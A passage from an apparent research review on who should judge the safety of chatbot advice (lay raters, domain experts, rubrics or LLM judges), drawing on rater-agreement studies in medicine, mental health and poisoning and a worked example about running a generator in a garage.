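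OpenAI tested this grader by comparing its verdicts with physicians' verdicts. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports 60,896 physician verdicts, covering 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the comparison on a sample of 3,000 and measured agreement with macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to "met" and "not met", so a grader cannot score well by always choosing the more common verdict. GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against the physicians, and the physicians scored 0.681 against one another.

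The model therefore applied the criteria about as consistently as another physician would, but this is a lower standard than it sounds because physicians disagreed with one another in 22.5% of cases. No lay raters took part, so the result doesn't show how they would apply the same criteria.

The closest test with human raters, in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury* (Reese, Zeneli and colleagues, 2026), used chatbots' replies to people with psychosis. Clinical psychologists and psychiatrists helped to write seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the reply validates the person's delusion or fails to suggest professional help. Two raters without clinical training, who had some guidance from clinicians, applied the questions to 64 replies. They agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.80), but no clinician rated the same replies, so we don't know whether their ratings were valid.

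The wording of the criteria makes a large difference. *RubricsTree* (2026), a method for evaluating health assistants, broke broad principles into small yes-or-no items, and an automated grader's kappa with a panel of six clinical experts rose from 0.43 to 0.79. Lay raters would probably benefit too, because judging whether a response "mentions calling emergency services" takes less medical knowledge than judging whether it "responds with the right urgency".

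A rubric can only penalise the mistakes its writer thought of. Suppose a chatbot recommends running the generator outdoors under a porch roof to keep it dry, and fitting an alarm. This answer earns 15 of 22 points on the invented rubric, because the rubric mentions garages but not porches. A lay rater who trusted the rubric would pass the answer, but a domain expert would notice the omission, since the CPSC rules out porches too.

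Another problem with adding up points is that enough good features can outweigh a fatal one. If a longer rubric offered 60 points for sound advice, an answer could recommend the open garage, lose 10 points for it and still score 83%. *ClinConsensus* partly addresses this by giving no credit to an answer that meets too few of its 30 criteria, but that rule targets thin answers more than dangerous ones. A safety rubric could fail any answer that met a criterion marked as lethal.

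Expert-written lists of criteria expose dangers that a general impression of quality could miss. In September 2026, Agnoli and colleagues submitted 3,611 HealthBench questions to Google and had GPT-4.1 grade the AI Overviews. The overviews earned 38.2% of the available points. Where physicians had anticipated a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim, 22.2% of overviews contained it. The low total partly reflects the format, because physicians wrote the criteria for a chatbot's reply and the overviews averaged 283 words, but it is harder to excuse a harmful claim on those grounds.

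A later version, HealthBench Professional, moves further from the public's questions, with 525 tasks based on clinicians' conversations with a model, selected from 15,079 (*MDIA*, 2026). *InclusionMed* (2026) reports length-adjusted scores on it because long answers can influence automated grading. In *Position*, Kaul and Khurshid (2026) criticize medical AI research for often treating human opinions as the truth even where better evidence exists, such as records of how treated patients fared. A rubric can have the same weakness, because anyone who applies it faithfully will repeat its writers' mistakes.

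These rubrics are all medical, but the method should work at least as well for household hazards, since official rules about generators, heaters and bleach are short and fairly stable. Someone with the right training would still have to write the rubric for each question.

### Language models as judges

A strong language model is trained on far more text about toxicology and electrical safety than most lay raters have read, so it might supply the knowledge they lack, but the evidence for this is mixed. In Szymanski and colleagues' study of answers about diet and mental health, the LLM judge agreed with lay users more often than with experts. Later comparisons have looked more closely at safety.

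In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026), three experts with psychiatric training rated nine replies from language models and one from a human for each of 1,000 people seeking help. Four LLM judges (GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) rated the same replies on the same five-point scales. The table shows how consistently each judge ranked the sources in the same order as the experts, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

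| Judge | Guidance | Informativeness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| o4-mini | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.26 |

All four AI judges did worst or nearly worst on safety. They were also slightly lenient, scoring safety 0.12 to 0.25 points higher than the experts did. Badawi and colleagues conclude that judging safety may take specialist knowledge that these models lack.

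A less worrying explanation for part of the result is that the models differed little in safety. The experts thought nearly all the replies were safe, and the nine models' average safety scores ranged only from 4.46 to 4.96, compared with 3.07 to 4.51 for guidance. Even a knowledgeable judge might score poorly when ranking models this close together. The statistic also compares averages over 1,000 conversations, so it can't show how often a judge missed a particular dangerous reply, which matters most for hazard advice.

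LLM judges can also have trouble with numbers. *LLMs as Judges for Domain-Specific Text* compares LLM judges with human experts on sentences that a model generated from sensor data for daily oil and gas drilling reports. Smaller judges failed to keep track of numbers and technical terms, even with a structured set of criteria. Larger ones were more consistent, but their reliability still varied greatly with the wording of the instructions and how their scores were combined. The reports aren't safety advice, but hazard advice also depends on numbers, such as keeping a heater three feet from the curtains.

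LLM judges did much better on plans for robots. In *PlanGuard*, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) looked for dangers that arise from a combination of steps. In one example, a robot turns on a burner and then puts napkins beside the stove, two steps that each look harmless alone. Three different models judged whether each plan was safe in the pictured surroundings, and the majority decided. On a random 1% of the plans, probably about 140, the majority agreed with three experts 96.0% of the time.

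This is the most encouraging result for physical hazards. The judges' majority vote did better than any single judge, with an F1 score (which accounts for both missed dangers and false alarms) of 95.7%, compared with 89.9% to 91.7% for individual judges. Pooling should help here, because each judge was right far more often than not and no single model was responsible for most of the disagreements with the experts.

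But the judges saw each plan with a note of the relevant safety precaution, such as keeping flammable things away from the stove. An earlier step had produced the note when creating the task. With these notes, which a chatbot's user does not supply, the judges were in much the same position as raters with a rubric.

Combining three AI judges' verdicts did not improve agreement with human raters in the psychosis study. The majority verdict had a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, compared with 0.75 for the best single judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other two models, with kappas of 0.68 and 0.56, could outvote Gemini. Agreement was nearly perfect on whether a reply had failed to suggest professional help, but the majority's kappa was only 0.34 on whether it had embellished the delusion, which takes more interpretation.

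Most of these judges date from 2024 or 2025, and today's strongest models would probably do better. None of these studies compared LLM judges with domain experts on written advice about gas, fire or household chemicals, so the size of the improvement on those topics is unknown. A developer should also avoid using a model to judge its own answers, because a model that wrongly treats an open garage door as enough may write the garage answer and then approve it.

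### Combining AI checks with human raters

If people and models make different mistakes, combining their judgments could be more accurate than using either alone. In the DeepMind experiment, Jain and colleagues built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, collected quotations and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by the share of runs that agreed. Overall, it was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the lay majority.

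But the lay majority was more accurate than the AI on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was low (62% or less). The lay majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. This division of labour works only if the AI's confidence drops when it is wrong, because nobody would recheck an error that it repeated in all 50 runs.

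The researchers then showed lay raters parts of the AI's work on the difficult sentences. Search results and quotations raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. They helped when the AI's verdict was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. The written explanations in the skin cancer experiment also helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. With quotations for the human raters and a majority vote, the combined system was right 91.3% of the time.

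Having a model argue both sides has produced less consistent results. In a separate experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people questioned GPT-3.5 about similar problems in law, medicine and Lojban. Those who first read its arguments for both answers did better when the model was wrong, but not overall. In the DeepMind experiment, showing raters two opposing cases made no clear difference.

In a later round with the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice, quotations no longer improved accuracy on the difficult sentences, and showing raters the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered it. Unaided individuals were right 82.7% of the time across all the sentences. Practice and feedback might therefore help as much as an AI assistant, at least for general facts.

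Those facts came from ordinary conversations with Gemini, and the correct verdicts came from careful human raters, not from specialists in each subject. Raters also checked one sentence at a time. This could catch the claim about the open garage door, which official pages contradict. But if an answer about cleaning with bleach left out the warning against mixing bleach with other products, this method would not catch the omission, because there would be no sentence to check.

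## How far can the experts be relied on?

Most studies of raters use experts' verdicts as the reference judgement, so a lay rater who disagrees with the experts counts as wrong. That is fair only if the experts are reliable. Experts have some of the same weaknesses as lay people. Physicians marked down answers they knew an AI had written, and were swayed by seeing an AI's suggestion first. Experts also disagree with one another, sometimes so much that it is unclear whose verdict a lay rater should match.

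### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), Jafari, Rust and colleagues wrote 90 messages from imaginary users with mental health problems and put each one to GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. Three certified psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes with a shared rubric. Each then scored all 360 answers alone, without knowing which model had written each one, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors.

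The main measure of reliability was the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers themselves:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{variation between answers}}{\text{variation between answers} + \text{variation between raters} + \text{other variation}}$$

An ICC of 1 means that all raters give an answer the same score. An ICC near 0 means that scores depend more on the rater than on the answer. By a common convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor and one of 0.75 or more is excellent.

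| Factor | ICC | Average from A | From B | From C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.09 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.16 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.19 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.20 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.20 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.26 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical next steps | 0.27 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
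| Active listening | 0.30 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Reliability was poor on every factor. The ICC across all factors combined was 0.27, so about 73% of the variation in the ratings came from something other than differences between the answers.

Jafari and colleagues emphasise that the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, although disagreement was very slightly higher on answers to people with hallucinations than on those about suicide. The six answers that divided the psychiatrists most all concerned suicide or self-harm. On suicide, scores lay an average of 0.60 points from the three raters' mean, compared with 0.46 on attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), the subject they agreed on most. That gap was statistically significant but small for a five-point scale. Disagreement was high on every subject and somewhat higher on the most dangerous ones.

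In interviews, the psychiatrists described three outlooks. Psychiatrist A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone, and generally passed it if it could not. B cared most about whether the user would seek help, and worried about answers "so cold or generic that the person closes the chat". C thought that an answer suited to one cultural community could be completely wrong for another, and gave the lowest scores overall.

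A and C disagreed most clearly on boundaries, which covers how well a chatbot explains its limits and recommends professional help. C wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Few answers had one, and C gave 332 of the 360 a 2. A was satisfied if an answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that A scored 4.

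### Does averaging solve the problem?

Developers usually deal with disagreement by averaging the scores. Jafari and colleagues argue that this produces a standard nobody holds. The average of A's 4 and C's 2 is 3, which the rubric defines as a partial disclaimer in a slightly over-directive answer. Neither A nor C had seen a partial disclaimer, since by the same definitions a 4 means the chatbot's role was clearly stated and a 2 means there was no disclaimer.

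They also doubt that discussion would help. The psychiatrists had already practised together, and longer sessions might only teach them to conform. Discussion also couldn't uncover the right answer if there isn't one. B said, "There's no blood test for a good response." In Stanford's *Study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing*, Jafari adds that if experts disagree, it doesn't matter whether a developer has 3, 10 or 1,000 of them. When the researchers polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference, opinions on safety, empathy and correctness split almost evenly.

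More experts would, however, make the average more stable. For $n$ psychiatrists like these three, its reliability would be:

$$\frac{n \times 0.269}{1 + (n-1) \times 0.269}$$

The reliability of the average rating is 0.52 for three psychiatrists and 0.77 for nine. The second figure counts as excellent, but it means only that another nine psychiatrists would produce a similar average, which could still be a compromise that none of them would defend.

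C's low marks for boundaries lower every model's score by roughly the same amount, so they hardly affect which model comes first. They matter a great deal if the developer sets a pass mark or trains a model to aim for the average.

The study is also too small to show how much psychiatrists in general disagree. Its three psychiatrists all trained in the United States, so they can't represent the whole profession, and a fourth might have agreed with A on nearly everything. Mental health advice is unusually hard to judge, because there is often no settled answer and the effects of a reply may take months to appear.

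The ICCs for harm may also be low because the answers varied little in safety. On the rubric, 5 for severity means no foreseeable harm and 4 means minor faults that are very unlikely to hurt anyone. The averages of 3.94 to 4.73 suggest that the psychiatrists thought most answers fairly safe. When answers vary little, even small disagreements produce a low ICC. *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses* reports a similar effect. Its raters agreed on the clinical risk score for 98.2% of 110 answers about blood vessels and surgery, but the weighted kappa was only 0.49 because nearly all the scores were alike. The psychiatrists' figures therefore don't show whether they would have disagreed about a plainly dangerous answer.

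Jafari and colleagues also interpret the harm scores in two opposite ways. In their rubric, a high score means an answer is safe, but their analysis treats psychiatrist C's high scores as a sign that C saw more danger, and as evidence that C had a coherent outlook. If C followed the rubric, then C, who was the strictest of the three on boundaries and empathy, judged the answers less harmful than the other two did. The three psychiatrists still disagreed, but their outlooks explain the pattern of scores less well than the paper suggests.

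A more precise rubric might also remove some of the disagreement. The boundaries score combined whether an answer states that it comes from an AI, which A and C could both check, with whether it has to say so.

### What a more detailed form can do

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) found much better agreement on suicide, the subject that divided the psychiatrists most. Six mental health clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users with varying levels of suicide risk, and three clinicians rated each conversation. Their form had 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the clinicians scored 0.77, compared with 0.15 for the three psychiatrists in the other study.

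The form may not fully explain the clinicians' agreement. The conversations varied more in quality, with 24% of ratings in the most harmful category and 31% in the best, which makes agreement easier to detect. All six clinicians also worked for Spring Health, the company that ran the study, and received feedback after every 30 conversations, so their agreement may partly reflect a shared company approach to rating.

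Even so, the three clinicians were unanimous on only 75% of the verdicts. In about 63 of the 1,350 pairwise comparisons of their ratings, one clinician chose "best practice" while the other chose "high potential for harm". A developer who had hired only one of the two would not have seen this disagreement.

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether answers about suicide, emotional reliance on AI and other mental health problems were desirable. These figures are harder to interpret because they include agreement by chance, which depends on how many of the answers the clinicians thought desirable.

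| Share of answers judged desirable | Agreement by chance | Kappa at 71% | Kappa at 77% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.09 | 0.28 |

OpenAI chose difficult conversations, so the true share may be closer to 50% and the kappa may be moderate. The physicians who graded HealthBench agreed in 77.5% of cases, so by this rough measure experts disagree only slightly more about mental health than about medicine as a whole.

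The clinicians' verdicts were still useful for comparing models. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. Random disagreement about individual answers is unlikely to explain differences that large. But the results could depend on OpenAI's definition of "desirable", which the clinicians had helped to develop.

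### Do experts agree more when the answers are firmer?

Raters have agreed more about some physical illnesses. In *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, five raters marked 252 answers about diabetic kidney disease, with a kappa of 0.85 for safety. Their ICC, the measure Jafari and colleagues used, was 0.65 for accuracy and 0.55 for empathy. Settled science probably does not explain all of this agreement, because the empathy figure was also far above the psychiatrists' 0.20, and kidney research does not make empathy easier to judge.

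Written guidelines give raters something definite to compare an answer with. In *Accuracy of ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini, Claude, and Perplexity*, two reviewers checked answers about pain from a pinched nerve in the lower back against clinical guidelines. Their agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.54 for ChatGPT-4o's answers to 0.85 for ChatGPT-3.5's. Each chatbot answered only nine questions, so one or two disagreements could account for much of that range.

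The evidence is less reassuring for poisoning, which is closer to household hazards. *Divergences in recommendations between the toxicological information service and two reference resources* (Angelats, Vilaplana-Mora et al., 2025) examines 213 cases in which staff at a Spanish children's emergency department phoned the national toxicology service. It compares the service's 321 recommendations with those in TOXBASE, a British poisons database, and a Spanish paediatric handbook.

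| Sources compared | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Phone service and TOXBASE | 0.32 |
| Phone service and handbook | 0.37 |
| TOXBASE and handbook | 0.69 |

The phone service's advice differed from TOXBASE's 46% of the time and from the handbook's 33%. The phone service tended to be more cautious and recommended treatment more often. Angelats and colleagues suggest that specialists on the phone may have had limited information, whereas doctors using the written sources have the child in front of them. If so, much of the disagreement came from missing facts about the child rather than different views of toxicology.

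Poison centres have also differed on standard cases. In *Differences in treatment advice for common poisons by poisons centres*, Good, Kelly and Bateman (2007) asked centres in different countries how they would manage the same four drug poisonings, and received replies from 11 countries. For an overdose of paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States), five centres recommended activated charcoal alone and the others did not. These replies are nearly 20 years old and may not reflect current practice.

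A low kappa can also make advice look more contradictory than it is. In *How Well do Online Triage Systems Agree with a Poison Control Call* (2026), Chary, Reid and Litovitz compared a US poison centre's advice in 800 low-risk cases with that of two online tools, webPOISONCONTROL and PoisonHelp. The centre told 93% of people to stay at home, webPOISONCONTROL 62% and PoisonHelp 17%. The tools' kappas with the centre were 0.22 and 0.03 respectively.

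But the tools rarely contradicted the centre. In most of the remaining cases they told the user to phone a poison centre. webPOISONCONTROL gave a final answer of home or hospital in 513 cases, and that answer matched the centre's in 501 (98%). The poster comes from the organisation behind that tool. Toxicologists also typed in the details, so worried parents might get different results.

No comparable agreement figures seem to exist for electricians, gas engineers or laboratory safety specialists who rate chatbots' answers. They would probably agree well on questions that an official rule settles, such as whether it is safe to run a generator in a garage. The Spanish results suggest that agreement could fall sharply when a question concerns one person's circumstances.

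### Safe for whom?

Experts can agree that an answer is sound and still misjudge the person who will follow it. In *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro general questions about health and money. Professionals in those fields invented users with low, medium or high vulnerability, based on factors such as income, illness and isolation.

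The rater was o3, an OpenAI model, not a human expert. It scored each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), first with no information about the user and then with a user profile. These are its average scores for the health answers.

| Model that answered | User unknown | Low vulnerability | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.08 | 5.36 | 4.54 | 3.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.01 | 2.82 |
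| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.06 | 5.33 | 4.18 | 2.88 |

On this scale 5 means safe and 3 means somewhat unsafe. The answers were the same in every column, so the drop of about two points came entirely from the information o3 had about the user.

One question was how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. The answer recommended eating a little less, walking more and stepping on the scales once or twice a week. That is ordinary advice, but counting and weighing could trigger a relapse in one of the invented users, a 17-year-old girl who had recently regained weight after anorexia. The answer advised people with a history of disordered eating to see a professional, but only at the end.

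The size of the drop is doubtful. The instructions allowed o3 to take a point off for highly vulnerable users, which could explain up to about half of the drop. The researchers also didn't check o3's scores against human experts' scores. The direction is easier to believe because the anorexia example makes sense without any scores.

Users can supply some of the missing facts. In a second experiment, the researchers added up to five details about the user to each question so the chatbot could adapt its answer. For highly vulnerable users who asked Claude about health, the average gap between the two kinds of score shrank from 2.22 points to 1.44.

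Experts on physical hazards can also lack relevant facts about the person asking. A fire officer might approve advice to leave a burning building by the stairs without knowing that the person uses a wheelchair. More training in fire safety would not give the officer that information, though it might help the officer notice that the chatbot should have asked whether the person could use the stairs.

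### A physician is not an electrician

Expertise is also narrow, so an expert could approve an answer that contains a fatal mistake in somebody else's field. Suppose someone asks how to run a fridge from a generator during a power cut. A physician knows what carbon monoxide does to the body, but may not know that plugging a generator into a wall socket can send current back into the grid and kill a repair worker. An electrician should know that, but may not recognise the early symptoms of carbon monoxide poisoning. Refuelling the engine while it is hot is also a fire risk, and fire safety is a third field.

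Poison centres don't rely on general medical training alone. They have staff trained in toxicology and also use consultants in narrower specialties, according to the National Academies. Even the primary care physicians in the skin disease experiment could name only about one condition in nine without help.

Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that HealthBench's physicians marking answers in their own specialty disagreed any more or less than those marking outside it. But they had to infer each physician's specialty from the questions that person had marked, so they could easily have missed an effect. Agreement among physicians also would not show that their verdicts were valid.

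### Why experts disagree

Experts who know the same established facts can still disagree for at least three reasons.

| Source of disagreement | Example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing facts | Can a child who has swallowed some tablets stay at home? | The name of the drug, the number of tablets and the child's weight |
| Uncertain science | How long after an overdose does activated charcoal still help? | Better studies |
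| Different values | How many needless hospital visits are worth accepting to catch one serious poisoning? | A decision about priorities |

Experts know what is already known in their field, which is the main thing lay raters lack, but expertise alone does not remove any of these problems.

Expertise does help when facts are missing, because an expert knows what to ask. In HealthBench, physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases when the question was unclear or left out something important, and in 13.2% when there was no such problem. A developer could therefore reduce disagreement by giving raters fuller questions, which costs much less than hiring more physicians.

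Physicians disagreed in 13.4% of cases where the only difficulty was genuine medical uncertainty, surprisingly close to the rate when there was none. This may be because they agreed that a good answer should admit the uncertainty. Experts who recognise that evidence is missing still can't supply it. Jafari and colleagues cite a review in which clinicians' predictions of suicide were barely better than chance, so clinicians can't determine from experience alone how dangerous a particular reply is.

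These explanations don't account for most of the disagreement in HealthBench. Missing facts explained only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed, and the strictness of individual physicians explained 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts. Some of the rest may be inconsistency. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked twice at the same breast biopsies and repeated their diagnosis of a borderline abnormality only 53% of the time. Averaging is a good way to reduce this kind of error.

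Averaging the experts' ratings does not resolve a difference in values. Psychiatrist C's strict rule about disclaimers might stop some users from relying too much on a chatbot but drive away others who have no other source of help. The poison centre and the online tools faced a similar choice about how readily to let people stay at home without speaking to a specialist. A toxicologist can inform that choice by estimating how many poisonings a stricter rule would catch and how many needless calls and hospital visits it would cause.

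## Which judgements need a domain expert, and which can lay raters make?

Toxicologists can judge whether advice about poisons is safe better than most parents can, but an ordinary parent is a better judge of whether the advice is easy to follow. A single quality score combines both judgements, so a rater who can make only one has to guess at the other. Developers can avoid this by asking for separate ratings, each from someone who can judge that part.

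### Who should judge which part

| What the rater judges | Example | Who should judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Is it obvious which step comes first? | Lay rater |
| Tone | Would the answer steady a frightened parent? | Lay rater |
| Whether a reader could act on it | Could someone in a fourth-floor apartment do this? | Lay rater |
| Presence of listed points | Does the answer forbid using a generator in a garage? | Lay rater with an expert's rubric |
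| Truth (food) | Does reheating make week-old rice safe? | Food safety specialist |
| Truth (electricity) | Is flooded wiring safe once it has dried? | Electrician |
| Truth (fire) | Will this extinguisher work on burning oil? | Fire safety officer |
| Quantities (chemicals) | Is this much bleach per bucket safe? | Toxicologist or chemical safety specialist |
| Omissions (gas) | What is missing from this advice about a leak? | Gas engineer |
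| Severity (poisoning) | Does a child who drank this need an ambulance? | Poison information specialist |
| Exceptions for people at risk (medicines) | Is this painkiller safe in pregnancy? | Pharmacist or physician |

The pairings of faults with hazards are only examples. An electrician would also have to judge quantities, omissions and severity in advice about wiring.

Lay raters suit the judgements in the first three rows because they resemble the people who will read the answer. An electrician may read "isolate the supply" without noticing that many householders would not know how. In their work on staged evaluation, Szymanski and colleagues suggest collecting lay users' views on clarity and format during usability testing. Developers often run these tests anyway, so the extra cost is low.

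Health educators already have a tool that scores only these qualities. *The Value of Web-Based Patient Education Materials on Transarterial Chemoembolization* describes a checklist developed by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, with 19 items on whether readers can understand a text and seven on whether it tells them what to do. Material that scores above 70% counts as adequate. The garage answer would probably pass both parts, because it is plainly written and tells the reader exactly where to put the generator. A developer therefore needs to keep these scores separate from any verdict on safety.

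In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues (2024) took 100 real questions from a German medical website and had 64 patients rate ChatGPT's answers for empathy and for whether the answers would have helped them. Three specialists in the relevant field also rated each answer and judged whether it contained potentially harmful advice. At least one specialist flagged 16 of the 100 answers. The specialists gave the flagged answers an average of 3.93 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 4.59 for the others, but the patients' ratings of the two groups did not differ.

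The specialists' lower scores are partly to be expected, since the same people flagged the answers and scored them. In 15 of the 16 cases, only one of the three specialists saw a danger, so some of the flags may have been mistaken. Nobody asked the patients about safety. Even so, a developer who used the patients' scores as a safety check could not have told which answers worried a specialist.

Gallstones larger than 3 cm are more likely to lead to cancer, a fact that mattered in the study. Patients could look this up, but they wouldn't think to unless they already knew that size matters. The same is true of most omissions, exceptions and judgements of severity, which is the main reason to give them to experts. *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)* (2025) offers a weaker reason. It calls medical professionals essential partly because they scored 82.3% on a set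 of medical questions, while Claude 3 scored 64.3% and GPT-4 scored 55.8%. Those models are now old, and the comparison did not include lay people.

### What a rubric changes

A small test in *RubricBench* (2026) shows that how much a rubric helps depends on who wrote it. Two people with experience evaluating language models chose the better of two answers in 100 cases. They were right 92% of the time with rubrics written by people and 61% with rubrics written by Gemini.

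The raters were the same in both conditions, so the rubrics probably account for most of the difference. The result supports having an expert write the rubric and someone cheaper do the scoring, though the study used two experienced raters rather than a crowd of lay people, and the cases were not hazard advice.

Any rubric needs a separate item for quantities. In *ChEmREF*, Surana, Ye and Swayamdipta (2025) asked six language models what to do about spills and fires involving 100 hazardous chemicals, and compared the answers with the *Emergency Response Guidebook*, the manual that US emergency crews use. Where the guidebook gave a figure, such as a 330-foot evacuation distance, the models gave a figure of the right kind only 20% of the time, and those figures were often too high. Quantities from ChemLLM, a model trained for chemistry, were about 120 times too high on average. Surana and colleagues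 warn that an overall plausibility score can miss such errors.

A lay rater can see when an answer omits the distance or gives one that differs from the guidebook's, but it takes an expert to judge whether a different distance, such as Maine's 15 feet for a generator, is still safe.

The expert also has to come from the right field. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compared researchers judging answers close to their own speciality with researchers judging answers in a neighbouring one. The second group abandoned their own answer for the model's significantly more often, and their verdicts agreed more with an LLM judge's than the closer specialists' did. The study used research questions rather than household hazards, but it suggests that a physician would be too ready to accept a chatbot's advice on wiring.

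*Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (2023), which introduced the medical model Med-PaLM, used a version of this division. One panel of clinicians wrote reference answers to 140 questions from the public. A second panel of nine clinicians rated those answers and the models' answers without knowing which was which. Five lay people judged only whether an answer was helpful and addressed the question.

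### The garage answer, part by part

The garage answer from the generator example shows what each kind of rater would add. In the column for a lay rater with a rubric, the rater uses the short generator rubric given earlier. The verdicts are all predictions, since nobody has run this test.

| Part of the answer | Lay rater | Lay rater with rubric | Domain expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording and tone | Good | Good | Good |
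| Warns that carbon monoxide can kill | Approves | Not listed | True |
| Forbids only the "living space" | Approves | Fails it for not saying "outdoors only" | Too narrow, since sheds and basements are deadly too |
| Recommends the garage with its door open | Probably approves | Fails it | False and possibly fatal |
| Says to shut the door into the house | Approves | Not listed | Does not make the garage safe |
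| Recommends a working alarm | Approves | Passes it | Right, but it needs a battery in a power cut |
| Gives no distance or exhaust direction | Probably misses both | Notices the missing distance | Notices both |
| Gives no advice for someone who feels dizzy | Probably misses it | Not listed | Notices it |

The expert finds several faults that the rubric lacks, and these should be added to it. For example, CPSC's safety alert on generators says not to run one in a garage, even with fans on, and warns that carbon monoxide can linger for hours after the engine stops. The criterion about an open garage door should therefore cover any garage, shed or other enclosed space, whatever the precautions.

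Weighing the faults also takes an expert. The outdoor answer is sound, but like the garage answer, it omits CPSC's recommendation that the alarm have a battery and the advice that anyone who feels dizzy should get to fresh air at once. A rater who only counted faults would mark it down for both. An expert would see that filling these gaps would improve advice that is already good, while the garage instruction could kill someone who followed everything else.

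### When an expert is worth the money

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to have an expert judge an answer instead of a lay rater. Let $q$ be the share of answers that are bad, $s_e$ and $s_l$ the detection rates of the expert and the lay rater, $L$ the loss from one missed bad answer, and $c$ the extra cost of the expert. For each answer, the expert catches an additional $q(s_e - s_l)$ bad answers on average, each of which would have cost $L$. The expert is therefore worth paying for when:

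$$q\,(s_e - s_l)\,L > c$$

Take a case in which 2% of answers are bad and the expert costs an extra $15 per answer. The lay rater catches 13% of the bad ones, as in the GPT-3 experiments, and the expert is assumed to catch 80%. Then:

$$L > \frac{15}{0.02 \times (0.80 - 0.13)} \approx \$1{,}120$$

So the expert is worth paying for if a missed bad answer does more than about $1,120 of damage. Someone who needlessly throws away a pan of rice loses only a few dollars. For the garage answer, if the developer puts the loss from a death at $10 million and one missed answer has a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing a death, $L$ is $2,000 and the developer should pay for the expert.

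The threshold moves a great deal with the inputs.

| Change to the example | Threshold for L |
|---|---|
| None | $1,120 |
| Expert catches only 50% | $2,030 |
| Lay rater has a rubric and catches 70% | $7,500 |
| Only 0.1% of answers are bad | $22,400 |

With a good rubric, lay raters catch most of what an expert would, so having an expert read every answer is less worthwhile. The detection rates are the least certain inputs. The 13% comes from medical answers that physicians had judged inaccurate, many of which were not dangerous. The 80% for experts is a guess, and experts disagree enough that the true rate could be lower.

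The $15 is also an assumption. For comparison, senior doctors in Rwanda received about $9.17 for each answer they evaluated in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026). If that were the whole extra cost, the threshold would fall to about $680. Specialists in richer countries would probably charge more.

The rule leaves out false alarms. If $F$ is the cost of wrongly rejecting a sound answer, and $f_e$ and $f_l$ are the two false alarm rates, the condition becomes:

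$$q\,(s_e - s_l)\,L + (1-q)\,(f_l - f_e)\,F > c$$

Experts could raise more false alarms than lay raters. If experts wrongly flagged 10% of sound answers and lay raters 5%, and each false alarm cost $50, the threshold would rise from about $1,120 to $1,300.

A more serious gap is that the rule counts the harm from a bad label in only one answer. If ratings train the model, the same mistake can recur in thousands of conversations. An error that costs 50 cents per conversation on average costs $1,500 over 3,000 conversations, which is enough to justify using the expert.

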